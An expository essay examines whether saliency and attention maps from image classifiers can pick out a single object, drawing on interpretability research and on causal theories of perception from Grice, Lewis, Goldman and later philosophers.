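# Whether saliency and attention maps can identify a single object in vision models

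## What the maps show and what identifying an object would require

Saliency maps and attention maps are overlays that show which parts of an image counted towards a computer vision model's output. Each small part of the image gets a score and is coloured according to it. People often take the brightest region for the thing the model was attending to. This habit matters in practice because such maps can be used to support clinical decisions in medical imaging, as *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (Zhao, Li and Berger, 2023) points out.

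A model might correctly label a photograph of a bird at a red garden feeder "hummingbird", and a heatmap of the result might highlight the area around the bird's beak and the rim of the feeder. The model could have been attending to the beak, the bird, the feeder, the bird and feeder together, or the whole garden. The example is realistic, since *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) lists bird feeders and red flowers as misleading cues for the class "hummingbird" in ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs.

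### From photograph to heatmap

The model in the example is a classifier, a program that chooses a label for an image from a fixed list. ImageNet classifiers commonly have 1,000 labels. The classifier computes a number for each label, called the class score, and chooses the label with the highest score. *SmoothGrad* (2017), a paper on making saliency maps less noisy, describes this process. Most classifiers can also convert the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and "class score" refers to the number both before and after the conversion. The output doesn't include a location, so a score of 0.90 for "hummingbird" is compatible with a bird anywhere in the frame, or with no bird at all.

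The classifier receives the photograph as a grid of pixels, commonly 224 by 224, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. Vision transformers, a widely used family of models, first divide the image into a grid of squares called patches, as described in *Self-attention in Vision Transformers Performs Perceptual Grouping, Not Attention* (Mehrani and Tsotsos, 2023). If each patch is 16 pixels wide, a 224 by 224 photograph has 196 patches. The patch boundaries don't follow the edges of objects, so one patch may contain the hummingbird's eye, half its beak and some blurred lawn.

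An attribution map gives each pixel or patch a score meant to show how much it counted towards an output. The simplest way to make one is to cover parts of the image and see how the output changes. *Salience Maps* (Bau, 2024) describes a procedure that Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus published in 2014, which slides a small grey square across the photograph, runs the classifier again at each position, and records how far the class score falls. Larger falls get higher scores on the map. This takes hundreds of runs for a single image, and Bau notes that the grey square is arbitrary, since a blur or a circle would work as well. Saliency maps are faster to make because they use the network's own arithmetic to trace the class score back to the pixels. Attention maps display weights that a transformer already computes as it mixes information between patches.

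Turning the scores into a heatmap takes several more decisions. Many methods return three scores per pixel, one for each colour, but a heatmap shows only one. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (Tětková, Dreier and colleagues, 2024), a study of classifiers for diseased and damaged barley, lists the usual ways of combining them, such as taking the average or taking the largest value regardless of sign. Discarding the sign makes evidence for the label look the same as evidence against it.

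Normalisation then rescales the scores to fit the colour scale. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (2019) does this in a common way, by taking absolute values, summing them over the three colour channels, capping the sums at the 99th percentile, and rescaling the results to between 0 and 1. In a photograph of 50,176 pixels, the cap gives about 500 pixels the same top shade, however much their scores differed.

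Normalising each image separately also gives practically every map a brightest region. Suppose covering the bird's head lowers the score for "hummingbird" from 0.90 to 0.20 in one photograph, while in another no position of the grey square lowers it below 0.88. Both maps peak at the same shade, although covering any part of the second photograph made little difference. Tětková and colleagues recommend using one normalising value for a whole set of images, which keeps the colours comparable. A reader who sees only a heatmap, without that value, cannot tell the two cases apart.

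The outline of a bright region depends partly on how the designer chooses to display the scores. Zhao and colleagues distinguish a mask, which shows only the pixels above some threshold, from contour lines and a continuous heatmap. In each format, the designer also chooses the range of scores to show. If a bird's beak scores higher than its body, raising the threshold can reduce the mask from the whole bird to just the beak.

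### Three meanings of a bright region

The reader of a saliency or attention map has to decide what a bright region means. It could mean that the class score is sensitive to the region, so changing the region changes the score. It could also mean that the region is sufficient, so the score stays about the same when everything else is hidden. The strongest interpretation is that the model represents an object there, meaning that its internal states treat the object as one thing, separate from its surroundings.

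*What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes sensitivity from sufficiency. A small change to a pixel may change the output considerably even though the image carries the same information elsewhere, and a pixel that barely affects the output may still be necessary to keep the prediction. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (2017) similarly distinguishes the smallest region that alone allows a confident classification from the smallest region whose removal prevents one, and the two need not coincide.

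Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, define sufficiency and necessity exactly for sets of pixels. A set is sufficient if the classifier still returns the original label when a mask hides every other pixel. It is necessary if hiding only that set changes the label. Both definitions also require that no smaller subset meets the same condition. These basic definitions consider only the label, so a set that keeps "hummingbird" in first place with a much lower score still counts as sufficient. Kelly and Chockler also give stricter versions that specify a level for the score.

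Representation is harder to define. *Affinity-based Attention in Self-supervised Transformers Predicts Dynamics of Object Grouping in Humans* (2023) offers one workable definition for vision transformers, in which a model carries information about objects if the patches with the strongest affinity to a given patch are likely to lie on the same object. For a patch on the hummingbird's wing, those patches should be on the rest of the bird, not on the feeder. A model could pass this test without using the grouping to compute the class score.

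In an invented example, the three readings pick out different regions. Suppose the full photograph scores 0.90 for "hummingbird". Covering the beak lowers the score to 0.40, covering the feeder lowers it to 0.70, and covering the tail changes nothing, so of the three regions, the score is most sensitive to the beak. On a plain grey background, the beak alone scores only 0.10, but the beak and feeder together score 0.88. No smaller region scores as high, so the beak and feeder together are the sufficient region. The model's internal states group together all the patches of the bird, including the tail, and leave out the feeder. A heatmap that peaks on the beak is therefore correct as a map of sensitivity, but wrong as a map of the sufficient region or of the patches the model groups together.

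The usual way of describing saliency maps doesn't distinguish between the possible objects. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* first describes a saliency map informally, before giving exact definitions, as a summary of where the classifier "looks". That description applies equally well to a beak, a beak with a feeder, and a bird.

### Attention in psychology and in transformers

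"Attending" is no more precise than "looking", and the name "attention map" seems to assume that the map shows attention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Attention* connects attention with the selective directedness of mental life and reports that theorists disagree about what this selectivity consists in. As a working account, the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines attending to a target as the subject's mind selecting it in order to respond to it. In vision, the target may be a location, an object or a feature. Selection alone is not enough, because retinal photoreceptors select certain wavelengths of light and this is not attention.

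A transformer's attention weights set how much each patch contributes to the updated description of another patch. *Affinity-based Attention in Self-supervised Transformers Predicts Dynamics of Object Grouping in Humans* traces the name "attention" to this selective mixing. Mehrani and Tsotsos call the name a misnomer for vision transformers. In their view, the operation groups similar patches, because the weights are computed from how similar the patches' descriptions are. Information also flows only forward through these networks, whereas human visual attention involves feedback and responds to the task.

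Lindsay (2020), in *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning*, likewise finds that transformer attention has less in common with biological attention than earlier recurrent models do. For tasks that unfold in time, the review suggests that the closest psychological analogue is priming, in which one stimulus influences the processing of the next. *Opening the Window of the Mind* also questions whether attention weights in language models amount to attention in the cognitive sense, since these models have no sense organs or intentional control. Velichkovsky, Mukhin and colleagues (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, consider comparisons between transformer attention and human gaze useful as a method but hazardous if taken literally.

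A particular model may still resemble a human observer in some respect. Lindsay sees a fairly close match between eye movements and networks that sample an image one glimpse at a time. But using the word "attention" for both models and people does not establish a resemblance, which needs a separate argument. A weight of 0.3 on the patch with the beak means that 30 per cent of a weighted mixture came from that patch. It does not show that the model attended to the beak as a birdwatcher does.

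"Saliency" also has two meanings. In an older usage, which Lindsay also describes, a saliency map marks the regions likely to catch the eye of a person or an animal, based on features such as edges, colour and depth. This kind of map does not use a classifier or a class score.

### One unit and its rivals

To identify an object, a map has to single out one unit, meaning the thing that the model used or perceived, and it has to exclude the rivals that would explain the same bright region. The photograph of the hummingbird offers at least five candidates:

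- the beak
- the visible surface of the bird, which is the side facing the camera
- the bird
- the bird with the feeder
- the whole scene

The beak is part of the bird, the bird is part of the bird-and-feeder pair, and the pair is part of the scene, so a high score on the beak is also a high score on part of the bird, the pair and the scene. The bird's visible surface occupies exactly the same pixels as the bird, because no pixel shows the bird's far side. No arrangement of scores over pixels can therefore favour one over the other, and telling them apart requires information from outside the map.

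Comparing a heatmap with an outline of the bird is only a partial test of whether the map identifies the bird. Zhao and colleagues asked people to judge whether the bright regions cover most of the object, whether they stay mostly within it, and whether they include its most characteristic parts. A map that highlights only the beak does poorly on the first criterion, and one that includes the feeder as well as the bird does poorly on the second. But the third favours a partial map if the highlighted part is distinctive, such as the head. That is reasonable in a study of how people perceive heatmaps, but a test of identification can't assume that highlighting the head is enough, because the question is whether the unit is the head or the whole bird.

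People who know their material well also struggle to decide which region is correct. Tětková and colleagues wanted human annotations of barley kernels to compare with their heatmaps. A kernel with pink fusarium, a fungal infection, often looks pinkish all over, so perhaps the right region is the entire kernel. A kernel counts as skinned if, for instance, a third of its husk is missing, and an annotator could mark either the bare area or the border where the husk stops. Recognising the abnormal part also requires seeing the normal part next to it, so that part might belong in the region too. For the comparison, the annotator marked only kernels where the answer seemed obvious.

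Sometimes the best candidate is a combination. *Saliency Maps*, a textbook chapter, discusses a photograph of ramen that a classifier labels "soup bowl". One map highlights some of the ingredients, including the eggs, and the area around the chopsticks. Another highlights the egg and the upper part of the bowl. The classifier may have relied on eggs plus chopsticks, or on the shape of the bowl plus some ingredients, and the chapter concludes that nobody knows which.

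A natural way to choose among candidates is to ask whether the output would have been different if a given candidate had been different or absent. If so, the output counterfactually depends on that candidate. Kelly and Chockler call this the but-for definition of a cause and treat it as a special case of a more general definition. The test gives a clear result when the output depends on only one part of the image, for example when covering the beak removes the label "hummingbird" and covering any other part does not.

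The but-for test can pick out more than one part of an image when the output needs several parts together. For example, if the score stays high only while both the beak and the feeder are in view, covering either one makes the score drop, so the test picks out each of them separately.

Redundancy, which philosophers call overdetermination, occurs when either of two regions is enough for the label, so removing one alone changes nothing. Trędowicz and colleagues give the example of a basket of strawberries, where a single berry is enough. Such a berry is a sufficient but unnecessary cause in the terms of *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* (2026). If there are just two berries, the pair passes the but-for test, but neither berry does alone. Under the general definition that Kelly and Chockler adopt, the pair is the cause. They also follow the computer scientist Joseph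 Halpern in counting each part of a cause as a cause, so both berries count and the definition gives no reason to prefer one.

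## The view that counterfactual dependence fixes what is perceived

According to a simple view in the philosophy of perception, closely related to the but-for test, a person sees whatever their visual experience counterfactually depends on. When someone looks at a clock, their experience would change if the clock fell off its shelf, but not if a similar clock fell in the next room. That seems a good reason to say that they see the first clock and not the second. H. P. Grice, David Lewis and Alvin Goldman each developed part of this view, but none of them held it in exactly this form.

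### Grice's causal condition

*The Causal Theory of Perception* (Grice, 1961) starts from the philosopher H. H. Price's proposal that a person perceives an object if and only if how things look to them causally depends on some state of affairs involving that object.

Grice supported the "only if" half with two cases. In the first, it looks to someone as if there is a clock on a shelf, and there is one, but an expert is producing the impression by stimulating the person's cortex. If the impression stays the same when somebody moves or removes the clock, Grice thought, we would say the person did not see the clock. In the second, someone seems to see a pillar straight ahead, and there is one there, but a mirror in front of it reflects another, similar pillar. The person sees the reflected pillar, not the one behind the mirror. The hidden pillar fits the impression at least as well, so fit can't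 explain why the person sees one pillar and not the other. The reason seems to be that only the reflected pillar affects how things look.

The "if" half counts too many things as perceived. How things look also depends on the sun and on the person's own eyes, and people looking at a clock don't normally see either. Price had tried to exclude such causes on the grounds that a change in the sun or the eyes would affect all of a person's visual impressions, whereas a change in the clock would affect only some. Grice replied with an example in which several objects on a dark night are each lit by a separate torch. Tampering with one torch changes how only one object looks, even though the torches may be out of sight.

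Grice's own solution was to specify the right kind of causal connection by example. On his account, a person perceives an object if it helps to cause their impression in the way that a hand in good light makes it look to its owner as if a hand is there. He left it to specialists in vision to explain what that way is. Alston (1990), in *Externalist Theories of Perception*, objected that this tells us only that the object someone sees contributes in the way that seen objects do. The objection is fair if the theory is meant to pick out the object, because anyone who chooses the examples must already know what people see in them.

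*Folk Intuitions about the Causal Theory of Perception* reports a study that asked participants how far they agreed that they would "see" an object in scenarios like Grice's. Their answers strongly supported at most a "no blocker" condition, roughly that nothing stands in the way of the object. The mirror in the pillar case is a blocker in this sense, so our judgment about that case may not rest on causation. But this is evidence about the ordinary concept of seeing, and the causal condition could still be true of vision itself.

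### Lewis on seeing and lucky matches

In *Veridical Hallucination and Prosthetic Vision*, Lewis (1980) asked which causal connections between a scene and an experience amount to seeing. He first considered the answer that someone sees if and only if the scene before their eyes causes a matching visual experience. An experience matches the scene to the extent that its content is correct, and its content is roughly what it tends to make people believe. For example, an experience that tends to make people believe there is a brown dog ahead matches a scene with a brown dog in it.

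Lewis thought this answer nearly right, but he described strange cases in which the scene causes a matching experience and the person still doesn't see. In one, a wizard casts a spell that makes the person in front of him hallucinate at random, and by chance the hallucination is of a wizard casting a spell. In another, a blind person has electrodes in the brain that can produce the experience of a certain kind of landscape. A light meter on the person's head turns the electrodes on whenever the average brightness of the scene passes a threshold. By chance, the person is facing a landscape of that kind, and it is bright enough to turn them on.

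Lewis rejected the obvious diagnosis that spells and light meters are the wrong kind of cause, and that seeing requires the standard process involving light, the retina and the optic nerve. He argued that this requirement would also exclude people who do see. His main example is a prosthetic eye in which a small television camera sends its signal to a computer, which stimulates the brain to produce matching experience. He thought that people with such a device would see, and he saw no need to limit how it might work.

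How often the experience matches the scene doesn't matter either. A prosthetic eye with a loose wire might work for only a moment, and its user would see for that moment. Someone else might have a long run of hallucinations that happen to match the scene without ever seeing anything.

What the wizard and light meter cases lack, according to Lewis, is a "suitable pattern of counterfactual dependence". If a busy street had been in front of the person with the light meter, and equally bright, the electrodes would still have produced the landscape. A prosthetic eye would have produced an experience of the street. Lewis's definition of the pattern starts with a large class of scenes that might have been before the person's eyes. It divides this class into many subclasses, which don't overlap and together make up the whole class, and sets two conditions:

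- any scene in the large class would have caused an experience that closely matches it
- any two scenes from different subclasses would have caused different experiences.

The light meter fails the first condition. The second condition rules out experiences that match many scenes only because they have almost no content. In pitch darkness, every scene produces the same experience. What little content it has is correct, but nobody could use it to tell one scene from another, and Lewis regarded seeing as a capacity to discriminate.

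The definition allows exceptions. A person who sees perfectly well would have had no matching experience if the scene had included a laser beam powerful enough to blind them at once. The definition also makes seeing a matter of degree, since the class can be larger or smaller, the subclasses more or less numerous, and the match more or less close. The user of a crude prosthetic eye with nine sensors, each registering only light or dark, could distinguish at most 512 kinds of scene. The definition sets no minimum number, and Lewis accepted that rudimentary prosthetic vision would produce borderline cases.

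Even a perfect correlation between scenes and experiences would not be enough for perception. Lewis imagined a computer that monitors someone's brain, predicts their random hallucinations a few seconds ahead, and shows matching pictures on a screen before their eyes. The picture and the experience always match, but only because the same earlier brain states cause both. Changing the picture would not change the experience, so the person doesn't see the screen.

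### The censor and stepwise dependence

In one of Lewis's own cases, which he called hard, a person's eyes work normally and the scene causes a matching experience through them. But a censor is standing by, and if the scene had been different in any way, the censor would have caused exactly the same experience by other means. The censor could be a being outside the person or a mechanism in their brain. It does nothing because the actual scene already produces that experience.

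The experience therefore doesn't depend counterfactually on the scene at all. Lewis concluded that the person is having a hallucination that happens to be correct. He argued that the censor makes a difference even when idle, because its idleness is part of how the scene produces the experience and would have ended if the scene had changed. He considered the person's inability to discriminate by sight decisive.

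*Censored Vision*, a reply published in the same journal two years later under the name Bruce Le Catt (1982), disagreed. Le Catt called the case a clear one of seeing and reported that most of the people he had consulted agreed. The reply keeps Lewis's account of the wizard and the light meter but adds a second kind of dependence, between neighbouring stages in the chain from scene to experience.

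Suppose the person is looking at a red door. The door produces a signal in the optic nerve, and that signal produces the experience of a red door. The censor monitored an earlier point in the chain, found nothing to correct, and did not intervene. This case raises two different questions.

If the door had been green, the nerve would have carried a "green door" signal, but the censor would have noticed the change and intervened further along, and the person would still have experienced a red door. If the nerve had somehow carried the "green door" signal while the door stayed red, the censor would have stayed idle because it had already found nothing to correct, and the person would have experienced a green door.

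So the experience depends on the nerve signal, and the nerve signal depends on the door, but the experience doesn't depend on the door. This is possible because counterfactual dependence is not transitive, so it doesn't always carry through a chain. Le Catt called this stepwise counterfactual dependence and proposed that either direct or stepwise dependence is enough for seeing, as long as it covers a suitably wide range of scenes. With two censors at different points, the chain needs three steps instead of two, and other arrangements could need more.

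Le Catt acknowledged that the correction has limits. It assumes that the censor is separate from the mechanism by which the scene causes the experience. If the censor is built into that mechanism, the case is unclear both intuitively and under the corrected account. Le Catt also did not trust anyone's intuitions about a case with infinitely many censors, where the experience might not depend on any intermediate stage.

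Lewis's verdict is more convincing if seeing is an ability to tell scenes apart, and Le Catt's if it is a process that actually takes place between a scene and a person. If Le Catt is right, an experience that stays the same when the scene changes doesn't prove that the person failed to see the original scene, because a backup cause may have produced the same experience after the change. Formal definitions of cause have their own ways of handling such backups.

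### Seeing a particular thing

Lewis's account determines only whether someone sees, not what they see. He explicitly set aside the question of what it is to see a particular thing, which raises all the same problems and at least two more.

One question is whether a person sees a thing that contributes to their experience but they don't notice separately from its background. *Objects, Seeing, and Object-Seeing* discusses an unnoticed moth. In a clear sense, the observer does not see it, since a child playing hide-and-seek could not say "I see you" in such circumstances. The paper also objects that, for Price and Grice, seeing even a flash or blur would count as seeing the object that caused it.

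The other problem is whether a person sees a thing when only part of it, such as its front surface, contributes to the experience. It remains open whether counterfactual dependence can ever determine if the person sees a bird or only its visible side.

Lewis's pattern of counterfactual dependence holds between whole scenes and whole experiences. When a person sees a room containing a cat and a chair, a change to either would have changed the experience. The person can meet both of Lewis's conditions even though nothing in his definition links the experience to the cat rather than the chair.

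On seeing particular things, Lewis referred readers to Goldman's *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge* (1976), whose approach he said he had largely followed. Goldman proposed that knowing something means being able to distinguish its truth from relevant alternatives. Suppose Sam sees Judy in the street and correctly takes her to be Judy, but her identical twin, Trudy, might well have been there instead. If Sam would also have taken Trudy for Judy, he is right only by luck and doesn't know that the person is Judy.

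The possibility of a mistake of this sort doesn't always rule out knowledge. Oscar sees a dachshund in a field and believes it is a dog. Wolves also visit the field, and he would have mistaken a wolf for a dog. But a wolf would have looked quite different to him from the dachshund, so this doesn't stop him from knowing that the dachshund is a dog.

Goldman therefore counted only alternatives that are "perceptual equivalents" of the actual situation. He described each situation by an object, its own properties, and its distance, orientation and surroundings relative to the perceiver. An alternative is a perceptual equivalent if it would lead to the same belief through a percept (the perceptual state the object causes) that differs from the actual one in no way that matters to the belief. If Sam doesn't use eyebrow shape to recognise Judy, for example, a difference in shape between Judy's eyebrows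 and Trudy's doesn't count.

With some simplification, Goldman's conditions for knowing by perception that an object has a property, without inferring it, are these:

- the object has the property
- the object, with its properties and in its situation, causes the percept in the way required for perceiving it
- the percept directly leads the person to believe, of that object, that it has the property
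- no relevant perceptual equivalent involves an object that lacks the property
- the person's tendency to form the belief from such a percept has an appropriate origin.

Goldman admitted that the last condition is vague. He added it for cases where, for example, a blow to the head makes Sam start recognising Judy by a mole on the same day that Judy happens to develop one.

Relevance also explains how a person can know that something is a dog when only its near side affects their eyes. Goldman noted in a footnote that the molecular properties of an animal's surface reflect the light, and that something could have the same surface on one side without being a dog. That possibility would threaten the person's knowledge only if it were a relevant alternative. Goldman left open whether there is always a correct set of relevant alternatives or whether the set varies with what the speaker has in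 mind.

These conditions concern what a person can know about an object, but they don't determine which object he perceives. Sam can't tell Judy from Trudy, but he is still looking at Judy, and his belief is about her. Replacing Judy with Trudy might not change his experience in any respect that matters to him, but removing her and leaving the pavement empty would. A test of dependence can therefore give opposite results depending on what replaces the object. Goldman didn't claim to have solved this part of the problem. He assumed that the object of a perceptual belief is the one that "perceptually causes" the percept, and left the question of which cause that is to a later paper, "Perceptual Objects".

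Alston's summary of that later paper describes three relations, all of which hold in the clearest cases of seeing. The first is environmental, and holds when the object is in front of the open eyes, light falls on it, and nothing opaque is in the way. The second is counterfactual, and holds when the object's apparent shape, size and colour would vary with the object in certain ways. The third concerns the mechanism, such as light that stimulates receptors in the eye. When only some of these relations hold, different ones may determine whether we count someone as seeing the object. For example, we say that people see things in mirrors because their experience varies with those things, even though the things are not in the usual position. Dependence is therefore only one of the important parts of Goldman's account.

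### Selecting the distant object

Visual experience depends on more than the object seen. Light travels from a clock to the eye, forms an image on the retina, and sets off activity in the brain, and a change at any of these stages could change the experience. But people see clocks, and they don't normally see their own retinal images. The distality problem, as Schulte (2018) called it in *Perceiving the World Outside*, is to explain why perception represents the distant ("distal") object and not one of the nearer ("proximal") causes of the experience.

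One way to pick out the distant thing that a person perceives is to choose the cause on which the experience depends most. Alston constructed this proposal to test it, and objected that a person might see a tree even if the experience depended as much on a process in the brain as on the tree, or more. This possibility defeats the proposal as a definition of seeing for every possible creature. It is less damaging to a claim about human beings, although Alston doubted that human experience does in fact depend less on the brain than on the object. He did not deny that seeing an object requires some dependence on it.

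Much of the recent debate concerns toads. Certain cells in a toad's brain respond to small, elongated things moving lengthwise, such as worms. According to the philosopher Karen Neander, a perceptual state is about whatever the system that produces it has the function of responding to, and natural selection explains that function. But selection favoured toads that responded to worms by responding to patterns of light on the retina. Garson explains in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* that the system then has both functions, and the theory gives no reason to say that the cells' activity is about worms rather than worm-shaped retinal images.

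Schulte's solution appeals to perceptual constancy, the ability to track a stable feature of an object while the stimulation changes. Balthazar's *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics* repeats Schulte's example of an object one centimetre high. Its image on the toad's retina covers 2 degrees when the object is far away and 32 degrees when it is very close, but the cells respond in the same way. Because the retinal image varies, an object of that size seems to be the only cause common to all the normal cases.

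Balthazar objected that something in the light can stay constant too. In his simplified example, a white surface reflects all the light that hits it and a grey surface reflects half. Under one lamp, the light reaching the eye from them has intensities of 6 and 3. When the lamp is dimmed to half its strength, the intensities are 3 and 1.5. If a visual system keeps colours constant by treating the brightest region as white and judging other regions in proportion, the white surface looks white both times. But the light from the white surface is also twice as intense as the light from the grey one both times. Constancy therefore gives no reason to choose the surface over this feature of the light as what is perceived.

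Uneven lighting shows which of the two the system follows. If light of strength 3 falls on the white surface and light of strength 9 on the grey one, the intensities reaching the eye are 3 and 4.5, and the system presents the grey surface as white. Real visual systems are far more complicated, but Balthazar argued that leading models of colour constancy also rely on some stable feature of the stimulation.

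Schulte could also require that a perceptual state represent the most natural of its normal causes, meaning the least disjunctive. This excludes a long list such as "this retinal image, or that one, or a third". Balthazar replied that being the most intense region is a relation, not a list, and that the properties that give surfaces their colour are often relational too. Garson considered the condition ad hoc and preferred an earlier solution by Fred Dretske. For example, a kangaroo rat may detect a rattlesnake by sight or sound, and may learn to detect it by smell. Because the rat can keep learning new signs, no fixed list of stimuli gives the content of its state, and the snake is what the signs have in common. In *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content* (2022), Schulte defended the appeal to constancy against Garson's criticisms.

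Dretske's solution handles Balthazar's example better, because no feature of the light is present when the rat only hears the snake. But it applies only to creatures that can detect the same thing in several ways and learn new ways of detecting it. When vision alone produces a state, dependence still requires a further principle to select the distant object.

### From seeing to attending

Grice, Lewis and Le Catt analyse seeing, and Goldman (1976) analyses perceptual knowledge. Applying their accounts to attention would require the further claim that a person attends to whatever their experience depends on in the right way. That claim is implausible as it stands, because someone reading the time from a clock may be paying no attention to the wallpaper, even though their experience would have been different if the wallpaper had been different.

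A better version would be about selection. If attending means selecting something to respond to, then the attended thing might be the one that the person's selection and response depend on. This version could exclude the wallpaper, but it would still have to distinguish the clock from its front surface and from the light that reaches the eye, so it would face the same problems as the account of seeing.

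Neither version of the step appears in any of the four papers. The two questions can easily merge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Objects of Perception*, for example, introduces its subject by asking what we attend to when we perceive the world, and what our attention focuses on when we look at a yellow coffee cup. This treats the object of perception and the object of attention as the same thing, which the further step would have to establish.

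Bence Nanay makes a similar-sounding claim about a different relation. In *Perception is not all-purpose* (2018), he argued that perceptual processing depends counterfactually on attention, which depends counterfactually on what a person intends to do. Someone who wants to call a cab with a phone attends to different features of it than someone who wants to throw it out of the window. A different intention would therefore have led to different processing, even with the same image on the retina.

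Nanay's most direct evidence is an experiment by Tjerk Gutteling and colleagues, in which participants prepared either to grasp or to point while keeping their eyes on the same spot. The action they prepared influenced activity in the early visual cortex, even though they never carried it out. Nanay proposed that attention explains this effect, since people can shift their attention without moving their eyes.

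Nanay's argument combines two dependences into one, so it faces the worry about transitivity that Le Catt's censor illustrates. He replied that such inferences fail when different things are held fixed in the two steps, and that he holds the sensory stimulation fixed in both. Even if this reply succeeds, the argument doesn't identify the object of attention. Nanay asked how processing would change if a person attended differently to the same scene. To find out which thing the person is attending to, one would have to ask how their attention would change if the things in the scene were changed.

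## The view that dependence cannot choose between an object and its parts

Suppose a cat is asleep behind a sofa with only its tail showing. Someone who comes into the room sees the tail, and would probably say that they had seen the cat. Their experience depends counterfactually on the tail, but also on several other things, so dependence alone doesn't seem to determine what they see. The argument has five steps:

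1. The experience depends on the tail's facing surface. If the surface were white instead of black, the tail would look different.
2. The surface is part of the tail, so any change to the surface is a change to the tail. The experience therefore depends on the tail.
3. The tail is part of the cat, so any change to the tail is a change to the cat. The experience therefore depends on the cat.
4. The surface, the tail and the cat all pass the test of dependence, and so does anything larger that includes them, such as the cat together with the sofa.
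5. If the person sees or attends to one of these things in particular, something other than dependence must select it.

Hidden parts can't disqualify the cat as the object seen, though a critic might object that the experience doesn't depend on the cat's ears, because the sofa hides them. Nobody sees every part of an opaque object. Someone looking at the front of a tomato sees the tomato, even though a change to its far side would make no difference to them.

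Another answer is that the person sees all of these things, some by seeing others. The philosopher Frank Jackson held in 1977 that people see an opaque object if they see a reasonably substantial part of it. In the same way, a coin that touches one wall of a building also touches the building. This account of seeing is plausible, but it leaves open whether a tail is substantial enough. It helps less with attention, which is supposed to be selective. A person can attend to the tail and ignore the rest of the cat.

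The problem is harder when the candidates include two whole objects. Suppose two birds are perched on a wire at dusk, so close together that a passer-by sees one dark shape and takes it for a single large bird. Her experience depends on the left bird, the right bird, the pair and the visible surface of each. This example is invented, so the verdicts on it below are inferred from each account, not stated in it. *3. Demonstration and Communication* (2019), a post on a philosophy blog, describes a similar imagined case in which two people discover that what looked like one fat slug is two skinny ones.

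### Context as the selector

Thompson Clarke proposed in 1965 that the unit depends on how people are dividing the object. He compared seeing with nibbling. If someone bites the tip off a wedge of cheese, it is true that they have nibbled at the wedge. But once people are treating the front and back halves as separate units, the person has nibbled at the front half. On Clarke's account, it is then neither true nor false that they have nibbled at the wedge, even though the bite is the same.

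Clarke thought that seeing works in a similar way. Someone who looks at a tomato ordinarily sees the tomato. If they ask themselves how much of it they can see, the facing surface becomes the unit they see, and when they drop the question, the unit is the whole tomato again. This explains why the philosopher G. E. Moore found it obvious that, strictly speaking, we see at most the surfaces of opaque objects, while most people find it obvious that we see the objects. For Clarke, Moore's description became true while he was asking how much he could see, but it doesn't hold for seeing in general.

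The difficulty is that changing the unit must change the experience as well as the description. Only the description changes with cheese, but Clarke thought that a person looking at the tomato who starts to think about surfaces comes to see something different, even though the light, the eyes and the tomato are the same. It is hard to believe that someone's visual experience depends on which question they have in mind.

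Ben Phillips objected in 2016 that Clarke's account also doesn't fit the way people talk. People often say that they saw a man and all of his toes, or a house and its beautiful façade. Such statements could never be true if a whole and its part couldn't both be units in the same context.

Phillips also gave context a role, but in his view, whether seeing a cat's tail is enough for seeing the cat depends on the context of the person describing what the perceiver sees. For example, an owner searching for a lost cat might accept that a neighbour who saw its tail had seen the cat, while a judge at a cat show wouldn't count the same glimpse as seeing the cat. Phillips argued that the notions of seeing an object that are useful in vision science and philosophy also vary with context, so the variation isn't just a looseness in everyday speech.

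On Clarke's account, the single shape formed by the birds is the unit until something divides it, such as a companion asking which bird is on the left. On Phillips's account, someone who wants to know whether the wire was empty could say that the passer-by saw the birds, while someone counting the birds might deny that she saw either one.

The passer-by can also have thoughts about what she sees, which is a difficulty for Phillips's proposal. If she thinks "that is enormous", the truth of her thought depends on what "that" refers to, and this shouldn't change with the interests of somebody describing her later. Phillips himself found it extremely plausible that a man's thought about a crocodile refers to the crocodile and not to its tail. Something other than the describer's context has to explain why the thought refers to the crocodile.

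Phillips (2017), in *Inscrutability and visual objects*, went further and argued that there is no fact of the matter about whether the visual system's representations stand for three-dimensional bodies or for their facing surfaces, because both interpretations are equally acceptable. The argument resembles W. V. Quine's thesis that the reference of words is inscrutable, but Phillips thought that the case for vision didn't require Quine to be right about language. The argument from parts and wholes shows only that dependence can't select the body over the surface, and by itself it leaves open whether something else can.

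### Looking like a material object

Mohan Matthen proposes in *Objects, Seeing, and Object-Seeing* that material objects have a distinctive look. They seem to carry their colours and shapes with them when they move, to occupy a definite place, to have a far side, and to be things one could touch or grasp. They also act as wholes, so that when a dog eats from a bowl, the bobbing of its head spreads to its haunches. Matthen gives objects this special status because animals have to deal with mates, predators, food and obstacles, all of which are material objects.

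This favours the cat over its tail. Matthen argued that people don't treat an attached part as an object in its own right, since nobody is afraid that a hand will come off when they shake it. They don't treat a group as one object either, and wouldn't be surprised to see a crow fly straight through a flock of geese. The sofa doesn't prevent the person from seeing the cat, because people can see a dog behind a fence without seeing the dog's outline.

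Matthen also describes two birds flying together. Their movements are so closely related that in many ways they form a single perceptual unit, but people still see two birds, perhaps because each is visually separate from the other. The birds on the wire, by contrast, have no visible boundary between them, so they would look like one material object with one far side. If one ruffled its feathers, the passer-by might suddenly see two birds, just as a camouflaged moth becomes visible when it flutters its wings.

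So Matthen's account of what it is to see something as an object implies that the passer-by seems to see a single object. It doesn't determine which thing she actually sees, because Matthen treated that as a separate question, on which he followed Grice's causal theory. But the left bird, the right bird and the pair all help to cause her experience, so the original problem remains.

In *What Do Object Files Pick Out?* (2022), E. J. Green defended a more permissive view of visual units. The paper concerns object files, temporary representations that the visual system is thought to use to keep track of things and their features. On a popular view, this system is tuned to three-dimensional, cohesive, bounded things. Green argued that the evidence for this view is equally compatible with a system that follows the general principles of perceptual grouping, and that further evidence supports the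 permissive view. Parts such as arms and groups such as flocks could then be units as well. The two birds would count as one unit because they are close together, similar and still.

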